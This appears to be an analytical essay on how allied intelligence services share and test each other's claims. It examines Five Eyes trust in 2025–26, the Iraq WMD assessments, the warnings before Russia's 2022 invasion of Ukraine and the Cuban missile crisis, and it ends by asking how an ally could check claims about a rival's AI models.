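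Bock thinks political systems explain the difference better, because democracies start by assuming other democracies are friendly and tend to settle disputes in ways that keep the exchange going. His evidence has limits, some of which he acknowledges. The British and Americans shared a language as well as a form of government, and two wartime cases cannot support a general rule. He also treats the Soviet Union as the weaker partner, although Britain badly needed the Red Army to keep fighting and would not let its mission retaliate when Moscow withheld intelligence. The Soviet case therefore looks more like Webb's case of a supplier with leverage than a fair test of whether a weak state will submit to a strong one.

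Bock also questions how voluntary hierarchy was in Walsh's clearest examples, since West Germany and South Vietnam depended on the United States before they began sharing intelligence. Walsh answers that in the German case, the Americans negotiated and paid for access they could have imposed. Either way, the German case offers little guidance for an alliance of established states, which may refuse to let a foreign officer into every department.

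### Who checks the strongest member?

Even where hierarchy works as Walsh describes, it mainly protects the dominant state, which can inspect a subordinate service and threaten to withdraw its funding. The subordinate state has no equivalent right to inspect the dominant one. Walsh identifies some protection for the weaker side. Joint stations also expose the United States to betrayal, and because UKUSA makes full sharing the norm, withholding by Washington would be a recognisable breach. But Britain would first have to discover that something was missing, and then be willing to risk losing the intelligence it still receives by complaining.

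Allies contribute very unequal amounts of intelligence. According to a 2017 report cited by Byman, the United States provided 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia through the Five Eyes. South Korea is outside the alliance, but it got 85% of its signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea from the United States, according to a 2016 study. These figures measure quantity rather than importance, but a country that relies this heavily on American intelligence often has none of its own with which to check an American claim.

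Byman, who interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts from the United States and allied countries, lists fear of American manipulation among the causes of distrust. Some allies worry that Washington shares only the intelligence that supports its preferred policies. South Korean analysts suspect it of both exaggerating and playing down the threat from North Korea. Some claim that the United States knowingly gave Seoul false information that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan, to keep South Korea afraid of the North. According to South Korean reports, Washington also withheld detailed intelligence when a North Korean submarine landed commandos in the South in 1996, to avoid escalating tensions.

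Byman presents these as South Korean allegations and does not establish that either is true. His interviews were anonymous and focused on problems, so they are better evidence of what allies fear than of how often it happens. Still, the fear contributed to South Korea's decision to build its own signals intelligence capability. Australian analysts have raised a related concern about their country's autonomy, citing its decision to join the Iraq war based on mistaken American intelligence.

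A weaker member can correct the United States if it has an exceptional source. Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, gives an example in *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. In 1983 a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Kremlin, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. British analysts thought the ageing Soviet leaders were increasingly afraid of an American first strike, but American analysts at first disagreed. Britain used a special channel to send the head of the CIA reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for the British. British analysts also helped the head of the CIA's London station write an 11-page memo for President Reagan to see.

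Here the weaker partner had a good source of its own and a way to reach the president, neither of which came from a right to inspect American intelligence. Omand says that most differences between British and American experts disappear once they get down to the technical details. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because partners who have spent decades reading the same reports may make the same mistakes. One former allied official told Byman that American assessments had shaped his country's view of the world in dozens of small ways, bringing the two into closer alignment.

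### Trust in 2025 and 2026

Political relations within the Five Eyes deteriorated after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, Vucetic and Ben Jaffel (2026) write that Washington threatened to remove Canada from the alliance that year because Ottawa would not accept its tariffs. Gioe is more cautious, citing a Financial Times report that one administration official had allegedly suggested expulsion. He adds that Canada's signals intelligence agency has since taken steps to reduce its dependence on the United States. Both countries will lose some coverage as a result, but Canada may also gain more material for checking American reports.

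Britain reportedly suspended sharing intelligence on the Caribbean in 2025 because it feared that the American military might be using it illegally. In 2026, according to Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, a leaked Pentagon memo suggested that the White House had threatened to withdraw support for British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands after Britain showed no enthusiasm for the American attack on Iran. The United States also paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, which Gioe says led allies to reconsider how much they could depend on Washington.

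None of these episodes shows that a member falsified intelligence. The Caribbean suspension was about how the recipient would use accurate reports, and the threats to Canada and Britain were about political obedience. But a partner has reason not to challenge an American assessment if it fears losing access, and reason to withhold a report if it distrusts how Washington will use it. Dafydd Townley, an intelligence scholar who gave evidence alongside Omand, mentioned reports that American agencies had kept some intelligence about the Ukraine peace negotiations from their allies. He said that if this was true, those allies might be making policy decisions without full information.

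Omand nevertheless told the Lords in November 2025 that intelligence cooperation with the United States was "as good as it ever was", though he stressed that he was retired and speaking for himself. John Brennan, who directed the CIA from 2013 to 2017 but has no first-hand knowledge of its recent work, also thought professionals on both sides remained committed. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel call the alliance brittle but agree that day-to-day cooperation has continued. In June 2026 the five members still issued a joint warning about AI.

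Omand's main historical example was the Suez crisis of 1956, when relations between the British and American governments collapsed but GCHQ and the NSA kept working closely on the Soviet intervention in Hungary. This shows that professional cooperation can survive a political rift, but it is little evidence of honesty between governments. British ministers had just hidden from Washington their plan to attack Egypt, and the codebreakers could share freely on Hungary, where their governments agreed.

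Brennan was more worried about political pressure on American analysts. He said that if he were in charge of British intelligence, he would try to keep the relationship strong while watching for any change in the quality, integrity and objectivity of what the Americans sent. British analysts can do that well when they have the same intercepts, but if they have only the finished assessment, they may not be able to tell whether the evidence has changed or whether officials in Washington have begun to want a different answer.

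## Why did Five Eyes members judge the Iraq evidence differently?

In 2002 and early 2003, the Five Eyes agencies worked from largely the same intelligence about Iraq's weapons but reached different conclusions. American and British agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Canadian analysts doubted that it had anything usable, and Australia's two assessment agencies came to disagree with each other.

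Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and UN inspectors destroyed large quantities of them after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned only in November 2002, so the agencies had to judge what Saddam Hussein had done in between. After the invasion of March 2003, American, British and Australian specialists searched the country as the Iraq Survey Group. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an American inquiry into the intelligence failure, the group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

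### What each country concluded

The American judgements below come from the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement by the US intelligence agencies. The British ones come from a dossier the government published in September 2002. Australia had the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which was inside the prime minister's department according to The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned*, and the separate Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO). In Canada, the small Intelligence Assessment Secretariat led the work.

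| Country | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2002 | Rebuilding its programme; probably a weapon within the decade, but unlikely before 2007–2009 | Has resumed production; probably has stocks of up to 500 tonnes | Has weapons and mobile factories |
| Britain, 24 September 2002 | Could build a weapon in one to two years if it obtained the nuclear material | Has weapons, from old stocks and recent production | Has weapons and mobile factories |
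| Australia (ONA), September 2002 | Highly unlikely to have a weapon; might build a basic one in four to six years | Highly likely to have weapons | Highly likely to have weapons |
| Australia (DIO), October–December 2002 | Has no weapon and is unlikely to obtain the material | Limited stocks in uncertain condition; no known production | No specific evidence of renewed production |
| Canada, late August 2002 | No convincing sign of rebuilding | At most very small old stocks, probably unusable; no convincing sign of production | The hardest to judge; no proof of a smallpox threat, but analysts could not rule it out |

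The American agencies had only "moderate confidence" in their nuclear judgement. They had "low confidence" in their ability to say when Saddam would use his weapons, whether he would attack the United States or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The case for an urgent war depended heavily on the answers to those questions.

Some American officials were as doubtful as the Canadians. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found the evidence for a serious nuclear programme inadequate. The US Air Force's intelligence director did not believe that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

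### How Canadian analysts reached their doubts

Alan Barnes ran the Canadian secretariat's Middle East and Africa division at the time. He drafted 21 of its papers on Iraq, supervised 20 more, and published a study of them in 2020. He also interviewed 11 people who had worked on the Canadian assessments. The Canadian Press, in a report carried by CKOM, describes him as far from neutral. Outsiders cannot fully check his account because much of the material is still classified.

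In the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*, Barnes explains that his analysts considered what Iraq would need to revive its nuclear programme as well as what it had tried to buy. A revived programme would have required far more equipment and raw material than the scattered purchases Washington cited. Iraq would have found it hard to hide everything, even with elaborate deception.

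Many American analysts assumed that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programs as soon as possible, so they attributed the lack of evidence to good concealment. The Canadians also believed he wanted the weapons in the long run, but thought he might have suspended the work. They could therefore treat the lack of evidence as a sign that nothing was happening.

An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose analysts begin with an 80% chance that Iraq has an active programme, and think a search would miss such a programme half the time. One search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 67%, and three independent searches that find nothing lower it to 33%. If they think Iraq can hide everything, the chance stays at 80% however many searches find nothing. According to the WMD Commission, some American analysts went further and took contradictory information as evidence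 that Iraq was still concealing its weapons.

Canadian ministers received these doubts unaltered partly because they did not need a more alarming version. Barnes writes that Jean Chrétien's government did not want to use the assessments to win public support, and that neither ministers nor their aides pressured analysts to change them. The prime minister's foreign policy adviser used the papers in his oral briefings.

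The pressure came from Canadian officials who feared for the relationship with the United States and wanted the analysis to be closer to Washington's. Critics also asked why anyone should trust a tiny office over the vast American intelligence services. The officials' fear was reasonable, because when Canada declined to join the invasion, Washington substantially cut the intelligence on Iraq it sent to Ottawa and took several months to restore it.

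Personal contacts also helped the Canadians. Barnes found that allied analysts often expressed reservations when they spoke to Canadian colleagues one to one. Their agencies' classified reports were firmer but still qualified, and their governments' public statements contained no caveats. The analysts' doubts gave the Canadians confidence in their own, and a partner that read only the public statements would have missed them.

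However, Canada kept its doubts from its allies. It normally shared almost all its foreign and defence assessments with the Five Eyes, at least in part, but it marked the secretariat's papers on Iraq "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid an argument with Washington. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which tended to support the American view, had produced a report that Saddam seemed eager to get a nuclear weapon quickly. The service withdrew the report after the secretariat objected, but the United States already had it. Nobody had lied to the Americans, but they believed that Canadian intelligence agreed with them because they had received the alarming report without the reassuring ones.

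### Two Australian agencies with the same intelligence

Australia offers a closer comparison, because its two agencies saw the same intelligence and served the same government, which joined the invasion. In July 2002 they jointly called the evidence of a nuclear programme "patchy and inconclusive". After the war, the Australian Parliament's intelligence committee examined their assessments and found that they had diverged in September.

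On 12 September, ONA found no firm evidence that Iraq was making new chemical or biological weapons. The next day it judged Iraq "highly likely" to have such weapons. Both judgments could be true, since Iraq might have kept old weapons, but the emphasis had changed sharply. The second judgment appeared in an unclassified paper that ministers used for public and parliamentary statements. DIO later noted that the contributing agencies had not formally cleared the final version.

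New intelligence alone does not explain the change, because DIO received the same intelligence and remained sceptical. From early September the agencies received about ten times as many reports on Iraq as before, but 97% of these came from partner agencies, and the Australians classed only 22% of the new intelligence as tested. DIO officials told the committee that they tried not to go beyond the available evidence and wanted to allow for institutional bias in what foreign agencies sent. The committee suggested that Australia's larger defence intelligence presence in Washington might also have made DIO more aware of the political mood there.

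The comparison has limits. The committee saw extracts from only 26 ONA assessments and 14 of the more than 189 DIO assessments. DIO was also partly wrong in thinking that Iraq had probably kept some old weapons. Neither agency made much use of the UN inspectors' findings, although these were independent of the Five Eyes. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence of revived weapons programmes.

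### The aluminium tubes

The claim about the tubes was the easiest to check, because American officials had some of them. The CIA appears to have seized about 3,000 in Jordan in 2001, on their way to Iraq. Most American agencies concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Many of the specialists who had the chance to test this conclusion rejected it. American centrifuge experts disagreed by late 2001, and experts at the Energy Department objected too. In January 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that the tubes appeared to suit rockets and could not be used in centrifuges without modification. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

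The WMD Commission says that analysts focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. But a country making rockets would order the same tubes, so the purchase was weak evidence of a nuclear programme. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story.

The public heard less about the disagreement than the agencies did. Both Australian agencies reported the American dispute over the tubes in July 2002. ONA left it out of the unclassified paper of 13 September, advised caution a week later, and by 19 December again seemed to treat the tubes as part of a nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) points out that the unclassified American estimate used phrases such as "most analysts assess" where whole agencies had rejected the conclusion.

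### Uranium from Africa

The CIA received reports in late 2001 or early 2002 that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. Within a couple of months, other American agencies judged the information not credible. According to the Australian committee, the Americans did not share this judgment with Britain or Australia. A former State Department analyst said his bureau had told ONA in early 2002, but later admitted he had no personal knowledge of this. The Australian agencies said they learned of the dispute in January 2003, when they received the full American estimate. Neither told ministers about it.

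Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) acquired its own intelligence on the subject in June 2002, and the September dossier included the claim. President George W. Bush mentioned it in his State of the Union address in January 2003. About a week later his secretary of state, Colin Powell, left it out of a speech to the UN Security Council because his department could not confirm the reports.

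The IAEA examined the documents behind the reports of a uranium deal with Niger, and announced in March 2003 that they were not authentic. Britain stood by its claim, citing a second source that it would not disclose. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee saw that intelligence and found the claim reasonable. The Foreign Affairs Committee, which had not seen it, thought it "very odd indeed" that the government was still reviewing its evidence eight months later. Outside experts could show that the documents were forged, but they could not test the second source. The public also did not hear at the time that the State Department's analysts had called the uranium claim "highly dubious".

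### Curveball's mobile factories

The claim about mobile biological weapons factories was harder to check because virtually all the American intelligence on them came from one man, Curveball. The German service that handled him was best placed to test his story. The WMD Commission criticised Defense Department collectors for failing to vet him, and CIA analysts for relying on him too heavily because he confirmed what they already believed.

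Serious doubts about Curveball emerged in the American agencies between the October estimate and Powell's speech in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about them, even though he was trying to remove questionable claims from the speech. The speech also included information from another source whom American intelligence had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports from a source they had found to be a fabricator, so analysts could keep using those reports.

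Others could at least look for the vehicles. UN inspectors found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no sign of banned activity. Just before the war, DIO wrote that confirming the story would require finding trucks or rail cars with the production equipment inside, along with evidence of its use. In September 2002 ONA referred to the "possible existence" of mobile factories, but in December it stated as fact that Saddam was hiding weapons work in mobile or underground facilities.

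After the invasion, American agencies suggested that two captured trailers could have produced biological weapons. A British team examined the trailers and concluded that they made hydrogen for artillery balloons, as the Iraqis had said.

### Repeated claims and Germany's agreement

One source could look like several because the same claim reached officials through different agencies, governments and documents. The WMD Commission notes that even in the American president's daily briefing, frequent reports on one subject gave an impression of confirmation even though they all came from the same source.

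The partners also treated one another's conclusions as evidence. In January 2003 ONA accepted the CIA's view of the uranium claim, which resembled the British one, as well founded because it was the mainstream view. ONA later said that Powell's speech "provides confirmation that Iraq has" weapons of mass destruction. But Powell's intelligence came from the American system that had already supplied much of ONA's own. Tony Blair made a similar argument to Chrétien, demanding to know why he could not see the danger when "we get the same reports". If the two governments had the same reports, Blair's agreement with Washington gave Chrétien little new reason to believe them.

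The origin of a claim is often hard to trace afterwards. Aldrich notes in *Whitehall and the Iraq War* (2005) that two British inquiries said defectors had played no part in Britain's picture of Iraq. Yet the September dossier cited "evidence from defectors" on mobile biological facilities. Aldrich asks whether this was CIA material that Washington had passed to London.

Germany's agreement seemed especially persuasive because its government opposed the war, so its intelligence service had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Aldrich writes that some doubters changed their minds when they learned that the German service also believed in the weapons. But an honest service can still be deceived, and German and American beliefs about the mobile factories may both have depended on the fabricator Curveball. If so, Germany's agreement added almost no evidence that the factories existed.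 French intelligence, by contrast, dismissed the Iraqi threat as a myth in 2002, and Aldrich thinks the Dutch were also sceptical.

### Error, pressure and public misstatement

The official inquiries agreed most closely on analytic failure. The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, weak vetting of sources and a reasonable suspicion that had become a presumption. Lord Butler's British inquiry of 2004, as Aldrich describes it, found that SIS had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 1994, SIS had also merged the staff who checked reports with those who collected them, which made it less likely to catch its own mistakes. Many analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to do so again.

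Political pressure is more disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and every analyst it questioned denied changing a judgement because of it. Two British parliamentary committees also cleared Alastair Campbell, Blair's press secretary, of improperly influencing the dossier. But evidence to Lord Hutton's later inquiry showed that Campbell had suggested sixteen changes, most of them to strengthen the wording, and that John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, had accepted many of them. Defence intelligence staff had objected to the dossier in writing, and were told that new intelligence supported it but was too sensitive to show them.

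The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) distinguishes bullying analysts from giving them subtle signals about which answers are welcome. An analyst who responds to such signals may honestly deny having been pressured, so the denials are stronger evidence against bullying than against subtle signals. In July 2004 the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the sudden change in American assessments in 2002 suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Barnes says Canadian analysts knew at the time that senior officials in allied countries were pressing for particular conclusions.

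The evidence of public misstatement is much stronger. An Australian parliamentary committee compared the unclassified American estimate with the classified judgements released in July 2003. The unclassified version omitted dissenting views, the table of confidence levels and an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. It also added that Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons against the American homeland. The committee saw no security reason for the omissions. It concluded that the changes to the American and British documents, taken together, exaggerated the intelligence.

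Britain's most notorious claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Defence intelligence staff objected that it came second-hand from a single source. *British Intelligence and the Case for Confronting Iraq* (O'Halpin, 2005) adds that the claim referred only to battlefield munitions, not strategic missiles. Blair repeated it in his foreword without that limitation. He also wrote of "continued" production of chemical and biological weapons, although Britain had no intelligence showing it.

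These changes support the critics who accused the British government of deliberately overstating the case for war. A week before publication, Blair's chief of staff wrote to Scarlett that the dossier did "nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat". Leaked papers also suggest that the leaders had settled on war by July 2002, before the dossier or the American estimate existed. On this view, governments used intelligence to win support for a decision they had already made. Heazle, in *Iraq real intelligence failure*, likewise treats the invasion as a failure of policy rather than intelligence, though that could be true even if no one lied.

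Aldrich does not think the governments invented the basic story, because the classified assessments were also wrong. He thinks any real deception probably concerned the legality of the war and the date of the decision to go to war. But leaders can sincerely believe that weapons exist and still mislead people about the strength of the evidence. The officials who prepared the public documents removed caveats they had seen, so the exaggerated certainty is harder to excuse as a mistake than the belief in the weapons.

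### Was Canada right by method, distance or luck?

Canada's method partly explains its sound judgement. Its analysts considered that the missing evidence might not exist, and its defence department had specialists who had taken part in earlier UN inspections. DIO and the State Department's intelligence bureau also reached sceptical conclusions while working for governments that went to war, so good analysis did not require distance from the decision.

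Distance from the decision helped the doubts reach the prime minister intact, but it was not enough to make every Canadian agency sceptical. The security service was as far from the decision as the secretariat, yet it still leaned towards Washington's view. Barnes suggests that it worried about its close operational links with the Americans.

Chrétien's views make it harder to judge how independent the Canadian system was. Sayle (2010), in *But he has nothing on at all!*, finds that Chrétien decided early and that professional advice only reinforced his initial reluctance. A government that already doubts the case for war has little reason to interfere with sceptical analysts, but Chrétien's might have treated an alarming assessment differently.

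Luck also played a part. In November 1990 American analysts had seen no organised Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, so they judged Iraq unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large hidden programme that had been much closer to success. The Canadians made a similar inference from missing evidence in 2002 and were right. They had better grounds for it, because inspectors had spent much of the intervening period in Iraq and had destroyed many of its weapons. Even so, one correct judgement does not show how often the same method would miss a well-hidden programme.

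## Why did allies doubt the correct warnings about Ukraine?

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain correctly warned their allies that an invasion was likely, but French and German intelligence and the Ukrainian government had doubts. Some allies had been too quick to believe claims about Iraq and were now too skeptical.

### From the first alarm to the invasion

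Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 but did not invade that spring. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, called it the largest concentration on the border since 2014, and Ukrainian sources counted as many as 80,000 soldiers. Later that year Russia held a large exercise, Zapad-21, after which important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition instead of going home.

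*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that by October, American intelligence pointed to a "significant strategic attack". American officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. They also judged that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours.

The United States then began sharing specifics with President Volodymyr Zelensky and European officials, and eventually with the public, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). President Joe Biden wanted Vladimir Putin to know what the Americans knew, so he sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow. Britain's SIS supplied intelligence on Russian intentions and worked with Ukraine's services, and GCHQ gave extra support to British officials in Kyiv.

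In early December, American officials gave the Washington Post satellite photographs and an estimate. They counted 70,000 Russian troops near Ukraine and expected up to 175,000, enough for an offensive early in 2022. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) says that reporters can spend years getting old military documents out of government archives, but received this one "on a platter". Officials were choosing what to release, so partners had some reason to ask what had been left out.

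The Baltic states accepted the warning. Estonia's foreign intelligence service independently estimated more than 150,000 troops. It judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. Other governments in Central and Eastern Europe also warned publicly that autumn, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough*.

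Predicting the day was harder. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Just under a week before the attack, he said he was "convinced" it would happen within days. The BBC's *Ukraine* describes a small group of intelligence officers who went to bed early for nearly a dozen days that month because they expected the war to begin in the early hours.

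These missed dates let critics accuse the Americans of crying wolf, but they should have reduced confidence in the main warning only slightly. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50% chance that Putin means to invade. If he does, the Americans will still name the wrong day 80% of the time, and if he doesn't, any day they name will be wrong. One missed date then lowers the partner's estimate to 44%, and a second lowers it to 39%.

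### The same troops, different conclusions

French and German intelligence could see the Russian build-up. General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, who took over French military intelligence after the invasion, said the service had a "clear and comprehensive" understanding of it from the Zapad exercise onward. Its analysts did not rule out an attack, which Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, called "part of the options". But they expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. They also thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other choices.

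In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of the German foreign intelligence service (BND), said Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. He thought thousands of scenarios remained possible, from more support for separatists to attempts to destabilise the government in Kyiv. BND officials have since argued that politicians ignored their warnings, so the doubt in Berlin may not have come only from the BND.

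Kahl's statement was close to Washington's position a few weeks earlier. In December Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin "had not yet made a decision", and this remained the main American view into January. The allies therefore agreed on what Russia could do and, for a time, that Putin had not made up his mind, but they disagreed about how likely he was to go ahead.

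Two careful analysts can disagree in this way from the same evidence. Suppose one starts with a 30% chance of an invasion and the other with 5%. Both think a large build-up is certain if Putin plans to invade and 80% likely if he is bluffing, so a build-up raises their estimates only to 35% and 6%. They also think he is 90% likely to send blood supplies to the border if he plans to invade and 20% likely if he is bluffing. When blood supplies arrive, as they did that February, the first analyst's estimate rises to 71% and the second's to only 23%.

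The French initially thought an invasion unlikely, largely because they believed it would be irrational. Unnamed European officials made the same argument, saying war would be costly and "such a mistake by Putin". Many outside experts also thought the Russian force was too small. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that a group of Ukrainian military experts wrote on 24 January that a full-scale invasion would be "an adventure with no chance of success".

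The sceptics were largely right that Russia would lose a great deal by invading. The first assault failed, and by August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. Gustafson and colleagues add that Western assessments had gaps on both Russia's capability and Ukraine's ability to resist, so the governments that predicted the invasion did not understand everything better than the French. But whether Putin would invade depended on the losses he expected. If he thought he would be in Kyiv in three days, the actual losses would not deter him. Gustafson and colleagues call the French mistake mirror imaging, which means assuming an adversary reasons as you would.

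### Did the doubters lack the evidence?

It is hard to tell how much of the American intelligence on Russian plans reached Paris and Berlin in a form their analysts could test. French military intelligence changed its mind the evening before the attack, after NATO allies sent it intelligence. If the allies had held this material for weeks, sharing it sooner might have persuaded the French in time to prepare, but it may have been new. According to a study of warning by the analyst Cynthia Grabo, a government with troops in position usually needs to order an attack only a few hours ahead. A partner that waits for proof of the final decision will therefore get it too late to do much.

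Even the United States may not have had direct evidence of Putin's intentions. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted it could read his personal communications. They thought it had more likely relied partly on intercepts of other Russian officials, more of whom had to know about the plans as preparations advanced. With access to those intercepts, the French and Germans would have seen more of the preparations, but they would still have had to infer whether Putin would invade.

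The memory of Iraq probably made American and British warnings less persuasive, but its effect is hard to establish. Gustafson and colleagues write that the Iraq war had damaged the reputation of both countries' intelligence services. Burkhard instead attributed the French doubts to the cost of a war, and Kahl emphasised that Putin had not decided and that diplomacy was continuing, though officials might prefer not to mention their distrust of an ally. Estonia also knew about Iraq, yet reached the same conclusion as Washington from its own assessment.

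Some Europeans also had a reason to hope the warning was false. They feared that supporting Ukraine could bring about the events the West wanted to avoid, so accepting the warning meant considering steps they thought dangerous. The Ukrainians had the most to lose from being wrong, but Zelensky's administration believed almost until the invasion that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade.

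### What publishing the intelligence achieved

American and British officials published intelligence to deter or delay Putin and to warn Ukraine and the rest of the world. They also wanted to discredit Russian claims before Russia could make them, a tactic known as "prebuttal". For example, they released intelligence about Russian plans to use sabotage and misinformation to create a pretext for war.

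Publication let outsiders check part of the warning. Anyone could examine commercial satellite images of the Russian camps, and officials could discuss them without revealing an agent. Lieutenant General Sir Jim Hockenhull, then Britain's chief of defence intelligence, later compared open sources to a screen on which officials could project their assessments. The images made the build-up hard to deny, but France and Germany already accepted it was real. The claim that Putin would invade still depended largely on secret sources.

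There is little evidence that publishing the intelligence changed allied governments' minds before the invasion. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that American assessments, however comprehensive, had no immediate effect on allies. The clearest change of mind was in French military intelligence, and it came after intelligence was shared privately.

Publishing the intelligence did not stop Putin from invading, although it may have made his pretexts less useful. Gustafson and colleagues say that Russia achieved some tactical surprise but not the strategic surprise that might have destroyed much of Ukraine's army. Publication may have helped prevent strategic surprise, but so did Russia's failure to hide a huge deployment.

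The case that the American and British campaigns influenced the public is stronger, though still uncertain. Gustafson and colleagues credit them with producing enthusiastic, united support for Ukraine and restoring the reputations of the two countries' intelligence services. But much of that support came after the invasion, and the invasion itself would have persuaded most people without any declassified reports.

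Publishing the intelligence put sources at risk, which gave allies some reason to believe it. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* also mentions the danger that repeated alarms would weaken trust. A warning meant to prevent an event can look false if it succeeds. If Putin had called off the attack, Washington could have claimed that exposure deterred him, but sceptics could have answered that he never meant to invade.

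### De Gaulle and the Cuban photographs

A familiar story from the Cuban missile crisis suggests that allies could once believe a warning without seeing proof. On 22 October 1962 Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state, went to Paris to tell President Charles de Gaulle that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. De Gaulle supposedly declined to look at the photographic evidence because he trusted the American president.

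The record supports only part of this story. In the *Dean G. Acheson Oral History Interview* (1964), Acheson said that de Gaulle first declined to see the photographs because a great nation "would not act if there was any doubt about the evidence". Later in the same meeting, de Gaulle asked for them and studied them with a magnifying glass. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, Sherman Kent, the CIA officer who presented the photographs, also described de Gaulle using a reading glass.

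De Gaulle's refusal seems to rest on Acheson's word, because Kent was waiting outside. Kent's later article, *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), repeats what Acheson told him but gives a different explanation for the refusal. In it, de Gaulle says that President John F. Kennedy would not have sent so eminent a man to misinform him. The French minutes, published in the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), do not mention a refusal. They show that, before the CIA officers brought in their pictures, de Gaulle had already said France could not object to a blockade of Cuba.

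The photographs also required trust. Kent points out that only trained interpreters could recognise most of the missile equipment, so leaders who looked at the pictures were relying on American experts. André Fontaine, a sceptical journalist at Le Monde, found a better reason to believe the pictures came from Cuba. Fidel Castro had publicly complained about American aircraft flying over the island, and he had no reason to help Washington prove its case.

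Acheson's claim to de Gaulle was also simpler than the claim about Ukraine. The missiles were already in Cuba, whereas Putin's allies and adversaries had to predict a decision he might not have made yet. Believing Acheson also required little of France immediately, because Kennedy had already decided on the blockade. De Gaulle described the message as "a notification and not a consultation". European governments that accepted the American warnings in 2021 and 2022, however, had to decide what to do for Ukraine.

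### What the doubt cost

The warning gave Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces before the attack. Governments that doubted it had less reason to use that time, though it is hard to say how much more they would have done. Ukraine misjudged which directions Russia would attack from, and the opening operations took it by surprise. In France, General Éric Vidaud lost his post as director of military intelligence in March 2022, and sources cited inadequate briefing on the threat. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and according to Der Spiegel, German special forces had to rescue him. He later said he had known the trip was dangerous.

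Allies that doubted the American forecast could still have prepared for an invasion. Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 10 units if Russia invaded. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of invasion exceeds 10%, so even the more sceptical analyst in the earlier example, who put the chance at 23%, should support it. Doubt does not account for all the harm, because the governments that believed the warning could not stop the invasion either.

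This case also does not show that allies should always believe an alarming report. The build-up of April 2021 did not lead to war, so a partner that predicted an invasion after every such build-up would have been wrong at least once.

Russia invaded within weeks of the final warnings, so governments soon learned which services had judged Putin correctly. A secret research programme may never produce an event that shows who was right. Groves got that confirmation about Germany's atomic programme only when the Allies captured its scientists.

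## What can one ally know about a rival's AI, and how have such claims fared?

An ally can check some claims about a rival's AI for itself. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with enough computing power can download a model and test it. Models that a rival has not released are much harder to judge, and a warning of a breakout would most likely concern one of those. The American government's 2026 claims about how Chinese companies build their models show how much of such a warning an ally can check.

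### What partners can check for themselves

| Evidence | How a partner can check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A released model with published weights | Download it and give it new tasks | What the company has kept back |
| A released model that people use over the internet | Test it, if the company allows access | Whether the company has a stronger version |
| Chips, power and buildings | Compare satellite images, trade records and electricity data | What anyone is running on the computers |
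| Records of who used a company's model | Ask the company or its government for them | Whether the users were who they seemed to be |
| Unreleased models, internal results and plans | See the intercept, agent's report or document itself | Whether the source is genuine, typical and up to date |

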